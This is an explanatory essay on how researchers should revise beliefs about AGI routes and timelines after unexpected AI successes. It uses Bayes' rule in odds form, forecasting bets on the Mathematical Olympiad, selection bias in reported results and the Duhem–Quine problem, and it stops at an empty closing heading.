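# How researchers should revise their views when an AI method succeeds unexpectedly

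## What is being revised when an AI method succeeds unexpectedly?

In May 2020 the AI company OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model, which is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict what comes next. It had 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), over a hundred times as many as the company's previous model, GPT-2. Little else had changed. The surprise was how GPT-3 performed on tasks it hadn't been specially trained for. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) tested it on more than two dozen datasets without changing its parameters, only putting instructions or worked examples into the prompt. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it scored 64.3% with no examples and 71.2% with a batch of them, matching or beating systems that other teams had trained for that task. On some other tests, such as judging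 whether two sentences use a word in the same sense, it did little better than chance.

Informed readers disagreed about how surprising GPT-3's results were. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern admits expecting the gains from size to tail off by about 100 billion parameters, and knew of nobody who had predicted in numbers where the new abilities would appear. Another pseudonymous writer, nostalgebraist (2020), who had used GPT-2 heavily, called GPT-3 "just a bigger GPT-2" and thought the paper dull. Two years later, Gwern recalled that most people had scoffed in May 2020, and that within six months researchers were explaining why they had expected the results all along.

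An unexpected success is a result that informed people thought unlikely beforehand. GPT-3 was one for many of them, though not for all. Its benchmark scores could not show whether OpenAI had found a way to reach general intelligence or had built a very good text predictor.

An unexpected success can change beliefs about which broad approach will lead to general intelligence, when general intelligence will arrive, and what present systems can do. In conversation, people tend to revise all three together, as if they were one belief. Bayesian reasoning, the theory of how probabilities should respond to evidence, requires revising each one separately, because the same result can be strong evidence on one question and weak evidence on another.

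### AGI, paradigms and the scaling hypothesis

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled people across nearly all cognitive work, but forecasters' exact definitions differ. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, lists eight, ranging from systems that can do most economically valuable work to AI that changes society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A forecast date is hard to use without its definition, because the choice of definition can matter more than everything else in the forecast. The review cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

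A paradigm is a broad approach to building AI, with shared methods and assumptions. AAAI (2025), the report of a panel convened by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, outlines the field's history using three paradigms. Symbolic AI represents knowledge explicitly, for example as facts and rules. Deep learning, the dominant approach today, trains artificial neural networks with many layers. Embodied AI is based on the claim that intelligence arises when a physical body interacts with a real environment.

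People use "paradigm" at different levels of generality. The transformer, the network design behind GPT-3, is a new paradigm on a fine-grained view but another variety of deep learning on a coarse one. AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* (2019) defines current methods as techniques that are already known and involve no "qualitatively new ideas", which helps, but people can still disagree about which ideas are qualitatively new. The claim that AGI "needs a new paradigm" is therefore vague unless the person making it specifies which level they mean.

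The scaling hypothesis is the view that larger models trained with more data and computation will yield general intelligence without a fundamentally new idea. Gwern distinguishes this strong form from a weaker one and attributes the weaker one to DeepMind as of 2020. On the weaker view, computation matters a great deal and each component of a mind can be scaled up, but researchers still have to invent and tune the components one by one. Sarma and colleagues also separate the question of whether scaling will keep producing gains from the question of whether those gains will suffice for AGI, which helps in interpreting any single success. GPT-3 was direct evidence that the gains were continuing, but much less direct evidence about whether they would suffice.

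Opponents of the scaling hypothesis favor different alternatives. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, argues that models that generate text piece by piece lack an internal model of the world, sensory experience and the ability to plan. He would still use deep learning, but would train networks to form abstract representations from observation. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, doubts deep learning more broadly and expects AGI to combine insights from deep learning with something else. Supporters of embodiment think that text and video, however plentiful, cannot teach an agent how to act.

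Doubts of this kind were still the majority opinion in one large survey in early 2025. The survey of 475 people accompanied the AAAI panel, and 76% of those who answered thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Fortune (2025) contrasted this figure with company heads' predictions that AGI was near. The respondents had seen five years of progress since GPT-3, but not the mathematical results of late 2025 and 2026.

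### Bayes' rule in odds form

A credence is the probability that a person gives to a claim. The prior is the credence before taking a piece of evidence into account, and the posterior is the credence afterwards. For a hypothesis H and evidence E, Bayes' rule says:

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

Here P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The awkward term is P(E), the probability of the evidence overall, since working it out means considering every way in which E could have come about. Comparing two hypotheses avoids the problem. Write the same equation for a rival, R, divide one equation by the other, and P(E) cancels:

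P(H | E) / P(R | E) = [P(H) / P(R)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | R)]

In words:

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however striking the evidence is.

Suppose a man wonders on a Thursday evening whether his neighbour is at home. She is usually out on Thursdays, so he puts the odds that she is in at 1 to 3, a credence of 25%. Then he notices that her kitchen light is on. The light is on nine evenings in ten when she is at home and three in ten when she is out, so the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.3 = 3. Multiplying 1 to 3 by 3 gives even odds, so his credence should double to 50%, which is still too uncertain for him to bet much on her being in.

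A light in a kitchen window shows that the bulb hasn't burned out, because a dead bulb gives no light. Similarly, GPT-3's results came close to settling that a language model could pick up certain tasks from a few examples. How far they favoured the scaling hypothesis depended on how probable the same results were if scaling was going to fall short of AGI. Someone who expected large models to keep improving on benchmarks and then stall would have found the results nearly as probable under either hypothesis, and so had little reason to change their view.

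### How the three beliefs come apart

GPT-3's developers thought highly of its abilities but doubted the approach behind it. Brown and colleagues wrote that scaling pure prediction "is likely to hit limits" and would probably need help from a different approach. They argued that the training objective gives every piece of text the same weight regardless of importance, that a useful assistant has to pursue goals as well as predict words, and that a model trained only on text lacks contact with the physical world. They suggested learning objectives from people, adding reinforcement learning (training by reward), and adding images. Whether a model with all of those additions still counts as a success for scaling depends, again, on how narrowly one defines a paradigm.

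Beliefs about the route to AGI are linked to beliefs about its date, and arithmetic puts some limits on how the two can be combined. A timeline is a person's probability distribution over when AGI or another milestone will arrive. The machine-learning researcher Alex Irpan has published his more than once, always defining AGI as a system that matches or exceeds people at almost all (95% or more) economically valuable work. In *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up*, Irpan (2020) gives his forecasts from 2015 and 2020, with a rough guess at how much of the progress towards AGI would come from computation and how much from better algorithms. Irpan (2024) revises both the forecasts and that guess.

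| Forecast made in | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by | Share of progress from computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2045 | 2050 | 2070 | 50% |
| 2020 | 2035 | 2045 | 2070 | 65% |
| 2024 | 2028 | 2045 | 2070 | about 80% |

The last column changed along with Irpan's credence in the scaling hypothesis, though it does not measure that credence. By 2024 he thought the hypothesis more likely true than not. The date by which he gave AGI a 10% chance moved seven years earlier, while his median date stayed the same. He explains that AGI will take a while if scaling stops, but probably will not take long if it continues.

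Can both halves of that be right? Let S be the scaling hypothesis. Then:

P(AGI by 2045) = P(S) × P(AGI by 2045 | S) + P(not S) × P(AGI by 2045 | not S)

In an invented example, a forecaster has 40% credence in S and puts the chance of AGI by 2045 at 80% if S is true and 30% if it is false. The total is 0.32 + 0.18 = 50%, so 2045 is the median. If the credence in S rises to 60% and nothing else changes, the total becomes 0.48 + 0.12 = 60%, and the median moves earlier. To keep it at 2045, the forecaster must lower another estimate, for instance by cutting the chance of AGI by 2045 given S from 80% to about 63%. Irpan described his 2020 dates as gut feeling, and it would be pedantic to hold him to the equation. But it does show that a belief about the route can change without changing the date only if some other estimate shifts to compensate, or if the date never depended much on the route.

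Scott Alexander's essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that the arrival date of AGI depends much less on which method produces it than sceptics suppose. The essay assumes for the sake of argument that language models cannot become AGI, then estimates how long a replacement would take using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted T years will probably last about as long again. In its usual form, the rule puts the chance of waiting more than x further years at T / (T + x). The transformer is nine years old, which gives a median wait of nine years for an advance of similar size and a 25% chance of one within three. Counting modern deep learning as sixteen years old gives a median of sixteen years and a 25% chance within about five. So a person could be certain that AGI needs a new paradigm and still expect AGI fairly soon.

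The argument is a good objection to inferring "far away" from "new paradigm", but it is weaker as a forecast. It assumes that one more advance of that size would be enough, whereas someone like Marcus may think several are missing. The forecast also depends on which past advances one chooses to count.

A success can even push back the expected date of AGI. François Chollet, co-founder of the ARC Prize (a contest built around reasoning puzzles that are easy for people), said in 2024 that OpenAI had set back progress to AGI by five to ten years because the industry had overindulged in language models. Afifi-Sabet (2026) revived the remark in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*. In terms of the equation, the success of language models lowers P(AGI by 2045 | not S) because it draws money and talent away from the alternatives. It is hard to test whether this diversion caused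 that long a delay, since nobody can observe how the field would have developed without it. Still, it is consistent to hold that systems became more capable while AGI moved further off.

Forecast dates can also shift without any particular success causing the change. Irpan revised his timeline in 2020 partly because he decided he had underrated how much research tools improve. Some areas had also moved faster than he expected and one, transfer learning (reusing what a system learned on one task for another), had moved more slowly. He took this as a sign of overconfidence and widened the gap between his 10% and 90% dates from 25 years to 35. GPT-3 prompted him to write, but he had changed his forecast before people began experimenting with it, and he did not think the model alone justified a radical change.

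### Surprises from 1997 to 2026

Researchers regularly cite GPT-3, among a series of other results, when they argue about the route to AGI. Some earlier forecasts were far off. Irpan recalls that Rémi Coulom, a leading developer of Go programs, predicted that superhuman play was about ten years away, and AlphaGo achieved it two years later.

| Year | Result | Main method |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | IBM's Deep Blue beats the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match | Fast search with hand-built rules for judging positions |
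| 2012 | The neural network AlexNet wins the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin | Deep learning on labelled photographs |
| 2016 | DeepMind's AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players | Deep learning from human games and self-play, with search |
| 2017 | AlphaGo Zero surpasses earlier versions of AlphaGo without studying human games | Deep learning from self-play alone, with search |
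| 2020 | GPT-3 performs many language tasks from a few examples in its prompt | A very large language model |
| 2025 | Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reach gold-medal scores on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad | Language models that reason at length before answering |
| 2026 | AI systems prove or refute mathematical conjectures that had stood open for decades | Language models, in many cases with computer-checked proofs |

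Deep Blue did not use deep learning, and the Go programs combined neural networks with search, a much older technique, so these successes did not all come from a single paradigm. Researchers still disagree about how much the success of AlphaGo Zero and the 2026 proofs was due to the method rather than the nature of the task, and about which ingredient of today's language models explains their success.

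## How much should one success change a belief?

Under the odds form of Bayes' rule, how much a success should shift belief between two hypotheses depends on how much more probable the success was under one than under the other. Surprise alone is therefore not evidence for any approach to AI.

Suppose a forecaster has 30% credence that deep learning, the current paradigm, suffices for AGI, and she is waiting for the results of two tests. In the first, a language model has to plan and run a month of experiments in a science its training data barely covers. She gives it a 20% chance of succeeding if deep learning suffices for AGI, and 5% if it doesn't. The second is an anonymous poetry prize. She gives the model a 5% chance of winning if deep learning suffices and 4% if it doesn't, because she thinks the winner depends mostly on the judges' taste.

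| | Month of experiments | Poetry prize |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success if deep learning suffices | 20% | 5% |
| Chance of success if it does not | 5% | 4% |
| Likelihood ratio | 4 | 1.25 |
| Overall chance of success, as she sees it beforehand | 9.5% | 4.3% |
| Her credence after a success | 63% | 35% |
| Her credence after a failure | 26.5% | 29.8% |

Her prior odds are 3 to 7, or 30%. Successful experiments would multiply them by 4, giving 12 to 7, or 12/19 = 63%. The poetry prize would multiply them by only 1.25, giving 3.75 to 7, or 35%. The prize would be more surprising because it is less than half as likely as successful experiments, but it would raise her credence by only 5 points, compared with 33 for the experiments.

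A failed month of experiments would lower her credence only slightly, from 30% to 26.5%, because failure was likely either way. Its probability was 80% if deep learning suffices and 95% if it doesn't, a ratio of 0.84. Weighted by their probabilities, the small drop after a failure and the large rise after a success cancel out, and the same rule applies to changes of mind in general. If a failure wouldn't have lowered her credence at all, a success can't raise it, so a supporter who planned to dismiss a failure as meaningless can't consistently count a success as support.

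The easiest number to neglect is the 5%, the chance of success if the favoured hypothesis is false. If the forecaster had thought harder about how far a limited system could get by imitating published experiments, and had put that figure at 15%, the same success would have raised her confidence in the hypothesis from 30% to only 36%.

### Hearing only about the successes

The ratio of 4 is right if the forecaster chose the test before anyone knew how it would turn out. Often people hear about a test only because a system passed it. Suppose that ten laboratories set the same kind of test in ten different sciences, and that she would hear of any success but of no failures. What she then learns is that at least one of the ten attempts worked:

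If deep learning suffices: 1 − 0.8^10 = 89%

If it does not: 1 − 0.95^10 = 40%

The ratio falls from 4 to about 2.2, and her credence rises to 49% instead of 63%. With fifty sciences, the ratio would be 1.08, and the news would barely change her credence.

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent under each hypothesis, meaning that once she knows whether deep learning suffices, the outcome in chemistry would not help her predict the outcome in botany. If all ten attempts were bound to succeed or fail together, they would count as one attempt and the ratio would stay at 4. Real attempts are partly dependent, because the laboratories use similar models on different problems.

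If she could see all ten outcomes, the correction might be larger still. One success and nine failures would give a ratio of 0.85, lowering her credence to 27%. Two successes and eight failures would bring the ratio back to about 4. So the same success can count for the paradigm when she hears only about the success, but against it when she also sees the nine failures. Hearing nothing at all would also be strong evidence, lowering her credence from 30% to 7%, though people seldom notice an absence of news.

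Mathematicians faced this difficulty when language models began to solve open problems. In January 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) pointed out that people and companies have little reason to announce that a model failed on an open problem, and that the failures they do announce spread less widely. He recommended a database in which Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven were logging both failures and successes on the Erdős problems, a large collection of questions left by Paul Erdős. The success rate was one or two per cent. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reports this rate alongside a proof from the same month that Tao called perhaps the most unambiguous case so far of AI solving an open problem.

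More than 600 Erdős problems are still open, so a success rate of even 1% or 2% would produce a respectable number of solutions. With so many problems, a single success is nearly useless for estimating that rate. If models solve each of 600 problems independently with a probability of 1%, the chance of at least one success is 99.8%, and at 2% it is practically 100%. Researchers can distinguish the two rates with a full log of attempts, since twelve successes in 600 would favour 2% over 1% by about ten to one.

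The models of January 2026 were soon out of date. By August OpenAI had announced solutions to ten problems whose main results, it said, had seen no progress for at least a decade, at a cost of under $2,000 each. But better models don't remove the bias. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, remarked that OpenAI had given no count of the problems on which it spent $2,000 and found nothing. Without that count, the ten proofs still show that the model could solve those problems, but they are much weaker evidence about how it would do on an eleventh, or about whether the approach behind it will reach general intelligence.

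Some tests avoid the difficulty of missing failures because someone fixes the list of problems in advance. First Proof is a challenge made up of ten research-level problems that other mathematicians had chosen. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes how the company ran an internal model on all ten and published its attempts. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) gives a similarly complete tally for AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that mathematicians tried on 67 problems. The system improved slightly on the best known solution in 23 cases, equalled it in 36 and fell short in the other 8. Researchers can use those figures in a likelihood ratio without guessing how many failures are missing.

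### The Olympiad forecasts of 2021

In November 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued for years about how AI would develop, each estimated the probability that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expected fairly smooth progress, while Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, expected sharper jumps. The Olympiad is an annual contest for school students with six problems, each worth seven points.

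Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by the end of 2025, double the figure on a public forecasting site at the time. Christiano began at 4%. He then looked up past problems and medal thresholds, found gold easier to reach than he remembered, and raised his estimate to 8%, but kept 4% for solving the hardest problem. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) summarised the positions as below 8% and above 16%, and after writing to Yudkowsky he treated the latter as exactly 16%.

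He also calculated, in bits, how much credit each outcome would give one forecaster over the other. One bit is a factor of two in the likelihood ratio. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(16/8) = 1 bit relative to Christiano. If none did, Christiano would gain log₂(92/84), or about an eighth of a bit, relative to Yudkowsky.

The two forecasts described slightly different events. Yudkowsky's was about whether the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025, whereas Christiano's was about a system built before the contest it entered. Before the 2025 contest, Christiano commented on the Manifold prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that he thought he would have said 10% if an AI could attempt the 2025 problems at any time up to the end of that year. Under those terms, a gold was about 0.7 bits of evidence in Yudkowsky's favor.

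Christiano's terms also barred a company from defining a hundred systems, or making a hundred attempts, and then reporting whichever one won. A system could write many candidate proofs, as long as it chose which one to submit itself. If a hundred companies each made a serious attempt, a single gold would settle the bet. Nobody had to discount the result for the number of entrants, because each man's percentage was already a forecast that at least one of them would succeed.

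In 2024 two Google DeepMind systems reached the silver standard, with 28 points. Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky gained credit, because Christiano had ruled that out for any medal below gold unless Yudkowsky made a forecast about it. In July 2025 an advanced version of the company's Gemini model reached gold. It solved five of the six problems within the contest's time limit and scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the gold threshold (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). It read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, and the contest's coordinators marked them. OpenAI announced the same score for an experimental model, whose proofs were marked by three former medallists. According to Reuters' *Google clinches milestone gold at global math competition* (2025), no AI system had crossed the gold threshold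 before. Christiano confirmed the result, and the market paid out.

Outsiders could not verify much of the method. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* quotes the contest's president, Gregor Dolinar, as saying that the organisers could not validate the amount of computation used or rule out human involvement. The commentary *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reprints a related worry from Tao, who imagined a team leader who lets six students confer, submits only their best answers, and silently withdraws if they have none. Their score would be a poor guide to how they would have done under the normal rules. These concerns matter most for comparing one company's model with another's. They have little bearing on the question Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about, which was whether any AI could produce those proofs in the time allowed.

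### Why the gold was worth only one bit

Someone who had trusted the two men equally and accepted their percentages as stated should afterwards have trusted Yudkowsky twice as much as the other. That looks like a small change for an event that made headlines around the world.

The reason is that both men had thought the gold unlikely. A ratio of 16% to 8% is the same as a ratio of 1.6% to 0.8%, regardless of how astonishing the event was. To gain three bits on Christiano's 8%, Yudkowsky would have had to forecast 64%, and he would then have lost about 1.4 bits instead of an eighth if no AI had won gold. He did not want to go that high. He generally held that such things are hard to foresee, which leads to moderate probabilities for many dramatic events and high ones for few. A forecaster like that will often be less surprised than his opponents but will seldom win by much.

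The factor of two compares two forecasts that were only loosely tied to the theories behind them. When a commenter objected that doubling Yudkowsky's weight was far too strong, Christiano largely agreed. He replied that each of them had thought about Olympiad problems for a few hours, and that the bet was imperfect evidence about whose picture of AI was right. He added that theorem proving had attracted little investment and had almost no trend to extrapolate, so the result bore little on whether progress is smooth in crowded fields. He also believed that he and Yudkowsky were hopeful about similar methods in this area, so the gold was hardly evidence for one's paradigm over the other's.

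Christiano expected the same event to change his views on other questions considerably. He wrote in 2022 that a gold might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did) from 25% to 40%. It might also raise his probability of a "hard takeoff", an abrupt jump in what AI can do, from 30% to 50%. Those revisions imply likelihood ratios of 2 and about 2.3, close to the ratio between the two forecasters. A ratio of that size is enough to raise a credence of 25% or 30% by 15 or 20 points.

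"Gold" also describes the result only coarsely. Christiano had mainly worried that a more traditional theorem prover would get lucky in a year with a low threshold, and he thought it very unlikely that a language model could solve hard, unusual combinatorics problems. Language models did win gold, but the one problem they missed was a hard combinatorics problem. A full accounting would use the probability each man gave to that whole outcome, but neither had stated one.

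### Two golds from one exam

With two companies reaching gold in the same week, it would be easy to count the evidence twice. Suppose the invented forecaster, still at 30%, thinks each gold four times as probable if deep learning suffices for AGI. Multiplying the ratios gives 16 and takes her to 87%. That is legitimate only if the two results are independent under each hypothesis. In general, the second ratio has to take the first result as given:

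**combined ratio = P(A | H) / P(A | R) × P(B | A, H) / P(B | A, R)**

Here A is the first gold, B the second, H the hypothesis that deep learning suffices and R its rival. Once OpenAI has a gold, a competitor with similar models and training and access to much the same research will probably get one too, whichever hypothesis is true. If she puts that chance at 80% under H and 75% under R, the second gold multiplies her odds on H by 1.07. This takes her credence in H from 63% after the first gold to 65% after the second.

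The actual results were closely related. Both systems were language models that reasoned at length in ordinary language, and they solved the same five problems and missed the same sixth. They also took the same exam, which Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) analysed using difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the US team. Five of the problems were rated 25 or below, an unusually easy set, and the sixth was rated 50, a level that only two other problems had reached since 2000. A system from a third company, Harmonic, writes formal proofs for a computer to check, and it solved the same five. So even systems built differently owed their scores partly to the same luck in which problems were set.

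OpenAI had arranged its own marking, so its gold could have been due to lenient markers or a leak. The official coordinators gave a rival exactly the same score, which makes those explanations less likely. The second gold is therefore fairly good evidence that the first was genuine, but it adds little to the first as evidence that deep learning will reach general intelligence.

Successive results depend on one another in the same way. In May 2025 Google had already announced that a Gemini model had solved a problem rated 30 from the American national contest, and Epoch AI concluded that the gold two months later showed better reliability but no clearly new ability. Someone who had already taken the May result into account could learn little from the July one. Christiano and Yudkowsky had made their forecasts in 2021, so for them the gold reflected nearly four years of progress. Writing before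 the 2025 contest, Christiano put that progress near the 90th percentile of what he had expected. His assessment and Epoch AI's are compatible because they start from what was known at different times.

In July 2026, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu reported the first perfect AI scores at the Olympiad, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* (2026). A perfect score required solving the hardest problems, which the systems of 2025 had not managed. But researchers weighing these scores should start from a credence that already includes the earlier golds. They should also remember that these were the first companies to announce a score that year, and that companies with worse results had less reason to announce quickly.

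### Are hypotheses about paradigms too vague for this?

A sceptic can accept the arithmetic but deny that it applies. The claim that deep learning suffices for AGI implies nothing about Olympiads, poetry prizes or dates. To reach a figure like 20%, the forecaster had to add guesses about funding, the difficulty of the test and how soon the necessary progress would come. Someone else could hold the same hypothesis, add different guesses and find that the same success counts against it. A more radical sceptic denies that theories have probabilities at all. On this view, we can throw a die many times and count the sixes, but deep learning either suffices or it doesn't, and we can't observe many worlds and count those in which it does.

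In a conversation from late 2021, the AI researcher Richard Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed whether GPT-3 was evidence that scaling would go a long way. Yudkowsky granted that it was some evidence for the view of Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, because Amodei seemed to have made something like a prediction in advance. Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky had made any early predictions of his own about what AI would do before AGI. Yudkowsky answered that none came to mind and that, under his model of the future, he was not supposed to know such things. Ngo later remarked that this position made it harder to find tests on which the two of them would predict opposite results.

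This reasoning uses credences, which describe how confident a person is, rather than the kind of probability the radical sceptic asks for. People can be more or less confident about an event that happens only once. The man who wondered whether his neighbour was at home had no series of identical Thursdays either, though he did have experience of her habits. We have much less experience of paradigms, which is a reason to distrust precise figures.

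A forecaster who is unsure of the exact chances is more honest if she gives ranges. Suppose she can say only that the success had a chance of 10% to 30% if deep learning suffices and 3% to 10% if it doesn't. The ratio of the first chance to the second then lies between 1 and 10, so her credence, which started at 30%, ends up between 30% and 81%. She knows that it shouldn't fall, but little about how much it should rise. If the first range started at 5%, the ratio could be as low as 0.5, and she couldn't even say which way to move. However, pairing the low end of one range with the high end of the other can exaggerate her uncertainty. Anyone who thinks the test is easy should raise both chances, and the ratio may stay fairly steady. If she is confident that it lies between 2 and 4, her credence should end up between 46% and 63%.

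She can also break the hypothesis into sharper ones. Perhaps deep learning suffices and will get there quickly, in which case the success had a 50% chance, or it suffices but will take decades, in which case the chance was 10%. If she gives the quick version a quarter of the weight:

P(success | deep learning suffices) = 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 10% = 20%

A calculation like this can produce a figure like 20%, and writing it out lets others dispute the guesses behind it. Besides changing her view of the paradigm, the success would shift her expected dates, because the weight of the quick version within the hypothesis rises from 25% to 62.5%. The same calculation is harder for the rival hypothesis, which includes approaches that nobody has thought of yet.

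Comparing stated forecasts, as Christiano and Yudkowsky did, doesn't require assigning probabilities to theories, so it works even for someone who thinks it meaningless to give the scaling hypothesis a probability. Each person states a probability for an event, and once the outcome is known, we can calculate the ratio of the probabilities they gave it. But this ratio compares the forecasters, and it is evidence about their theories only to the extent that the theories guided their forecasts. The choice of questions can also distort the comparison. Christiano thought he had suffered from adverse selection, because Yudkowsky had picked out the forecast he most disagreed with. Yudkowsky stressed that he had first named several events that seemed more probable on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years, which might take decades to settle.

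The vagueness objection holds against anyone who calls a success a vindication without having said how probable it was on the other view. It doesn't show that successes are irrelevant, but a hypothesis kept loose enough to survive any failure gains nothing from a success. Successes usually change a belief slowly. In the discussion of the bet, Christiano wrote, "I don't think worldviews usually get falsified so much as modestly undermined". Going from 30% to 90% takes a combined likelihood ratio of 21, or about 4.4 bits. At one bit for each Olympiad gold, that requires four or five independent results of the same weight. Christiano regretted that he and Yudkowsky did not have a bigger portfolio of bets.

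## Was the method powerful, or was the task easier than it looked?

The forecaster who gave a limited language model a 5% chance of running a month of experiments based that estimate on her view of the model and on an assumption that the experiments require broad ability. If the model succeeds, its method may be more general than she thought, or the task may need less generality than she thought, and she can't tell which from the success alone.

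Philosophers of science call this the Duhem–Quine problem. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in the early twentieth century that physicists never test a hypothesis by itself. To derive a prediction from it, they have to add auxiliary assumptions, such as beliefs about their instruments and about what else is acting on the thing they measure. If the prediction fails, they learn that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but not which. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the argument from physics to all knowledge.

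The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* recounts how astronomers in this position have guessed both rightly and wrongly. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and dropped the assumption that there were only seven planets. Their calculations led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. When Mercury also strayed, they again kept the theory and proposed a planet called Vulcan. Vulcan did not exist, and Einstein's general relativity eventually explained Mercury's orbit. Gershman (2019) notes that Urbain Le Verrier, who had helped to find Neptune, died convinced that Vulcan existed.

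Duhem wrote about failed predictions, and an unexpected success is a failed prediction for anyone who thought the method would fail. They expected failure because they believed both that the method isn't general and that the task needs a general method, so the success counts against the two beliefs taken together.

### An example with two unknowns

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that a new method is general, meaning it would work across most cognitive tasks, and a 60% chance that a certain task needs a general method. She treats the two questions as independent. She gives the method a 2% chance of succeeding at the task if the task needs a general method and this one isn't general, and a 50% chance otherwise.

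| Method | Task | Credence before | Chance of success | Credence after a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Needs generality | 18% | 50% | 30% |
| General | Does not | 12% | 50% | 20% |
| Not general | Needs generality | 42% | 2% | 3% |
| Not general | Does not | 28% | 50% | 47% |

Adding the rows gives her updated credences under Bayes' rule. The unexpected success raises her credence that the method is general from 30% to 50% and lowers her credence that the task needs generality from 60% to 33%.

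If she had started with 90% credence that the task needs generality, with everything else the same, she would have ended with 76% credence that the method is general and 75% that the task needs generality. The likelihood ratio in favour of a general method would have been 7.4 instead of 2.4. So two people who start with the same opinion of a method can watch it succeed and rightly reach very different opinions of it, because they disagreed beforehand about the task.

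The success also makes her two beliefs depend on each other. Before it, learning more about the task would not have changed her credence in the method. Afterwards, proof that the task needed generality would raise that credence from 50% to 91%, while proof that it didn't would return it to 30%, its level before the success. This is why it is worth studying a task after a machine has mastered it.

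Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, argues in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996) that calculations of this kind don't solve Duhem's problem. They can't pinpoint which belief is false, she says, because the answer depends on the degrees of belief a person started with. The example partly supports her, since raising one starting figure from 60% to 90% changed the result a great deal. But with either figure, the calculation nearly rules out the same combination, a narrow method and a task that needs generality. Researchers can then test between the remaining possibilities, for instance by trying the method on different tasks or trying a plainly narrow method on the same one.

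### Hofstadter and Deep Blue

Chess eventually provided the second kind of test. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program that only played chess would ever be able to beat anyone. Programs that could do so would be "programs of general intelligence", and one of them might turn down a game because it was bored and wanted to talk about poetry.

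In February 1996, IBM's Deep Blue won the first game of a match against Garry Kasparov but lost the match. In a New York Times story, which The Spokesman-Review printed as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, Hofstadter called the game a watershed but said it had nothing to do with computers becoming intelligent. "I used to think chess required thought," he said. "Now, I realize it doesn't." He said a machine could bypass deep thinking in chess, just as one can fly without flapping wings.

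The arithmetic supports his response, even if it can sound like an excuse. Suppose he had been 90% sure that chess at this level needs generality and had given Deep Blue a 1% chance of being general. With the same chances of success as before, a win should lower the first probability to 31% and raise the second to only 7%. Nearly all of the revision concerns the task because the evidence that the machine wasn't general was so strong. After the 1996 match, for example, the computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that Deep Blue could not say what checkmate is, or whether a bishop now on a black square could ever stand on a white one.

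Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrongly predicted in 1957 that a computer would be chess champion within ten years. He told the Times that he had expected programs to succeed by choosing well which moves to examine, and had not understood how much brute calculation would contribute. He still called what Deep Blue did thinking. The philosopher John Searle replied that chess is mathematically trivial because nothing in it is hidden, so a machine that beats us at it matters no more than a pocket calculator.

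Deep Blue won the rematch in May 1997. *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (McDermott, 1997) opens with the AI researcher Drew McDermott admitting that a year earlier he had told his students it would be many years before computers could challenge the best players. He agreed that the machine was unintelligent, because it could do nothing but choose chess moves. But he rejected the popular argument that it couldn't be intelligent because it searched blindly. If anyone ever explains intelligence, he wrote, the explanation will consist of small steps that are not themselves intelligent, and a neuron is as blind as a line of code. He compared denying that Deep Blue thinks about chess to denying that an aeroplane flies because its wings don't flap.

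Hofstadter and McDermott disagreed about the word "thought" but agreed that the method was narrow, and the narrowness was what mattered for the route to general intelligence. Because a plainly narrow machine had won at chess, chess was a poor test of generality, and later chess victories by other methods could not be strong evidence of generality either.

### The 2017 exchange over AlphaGo Zero

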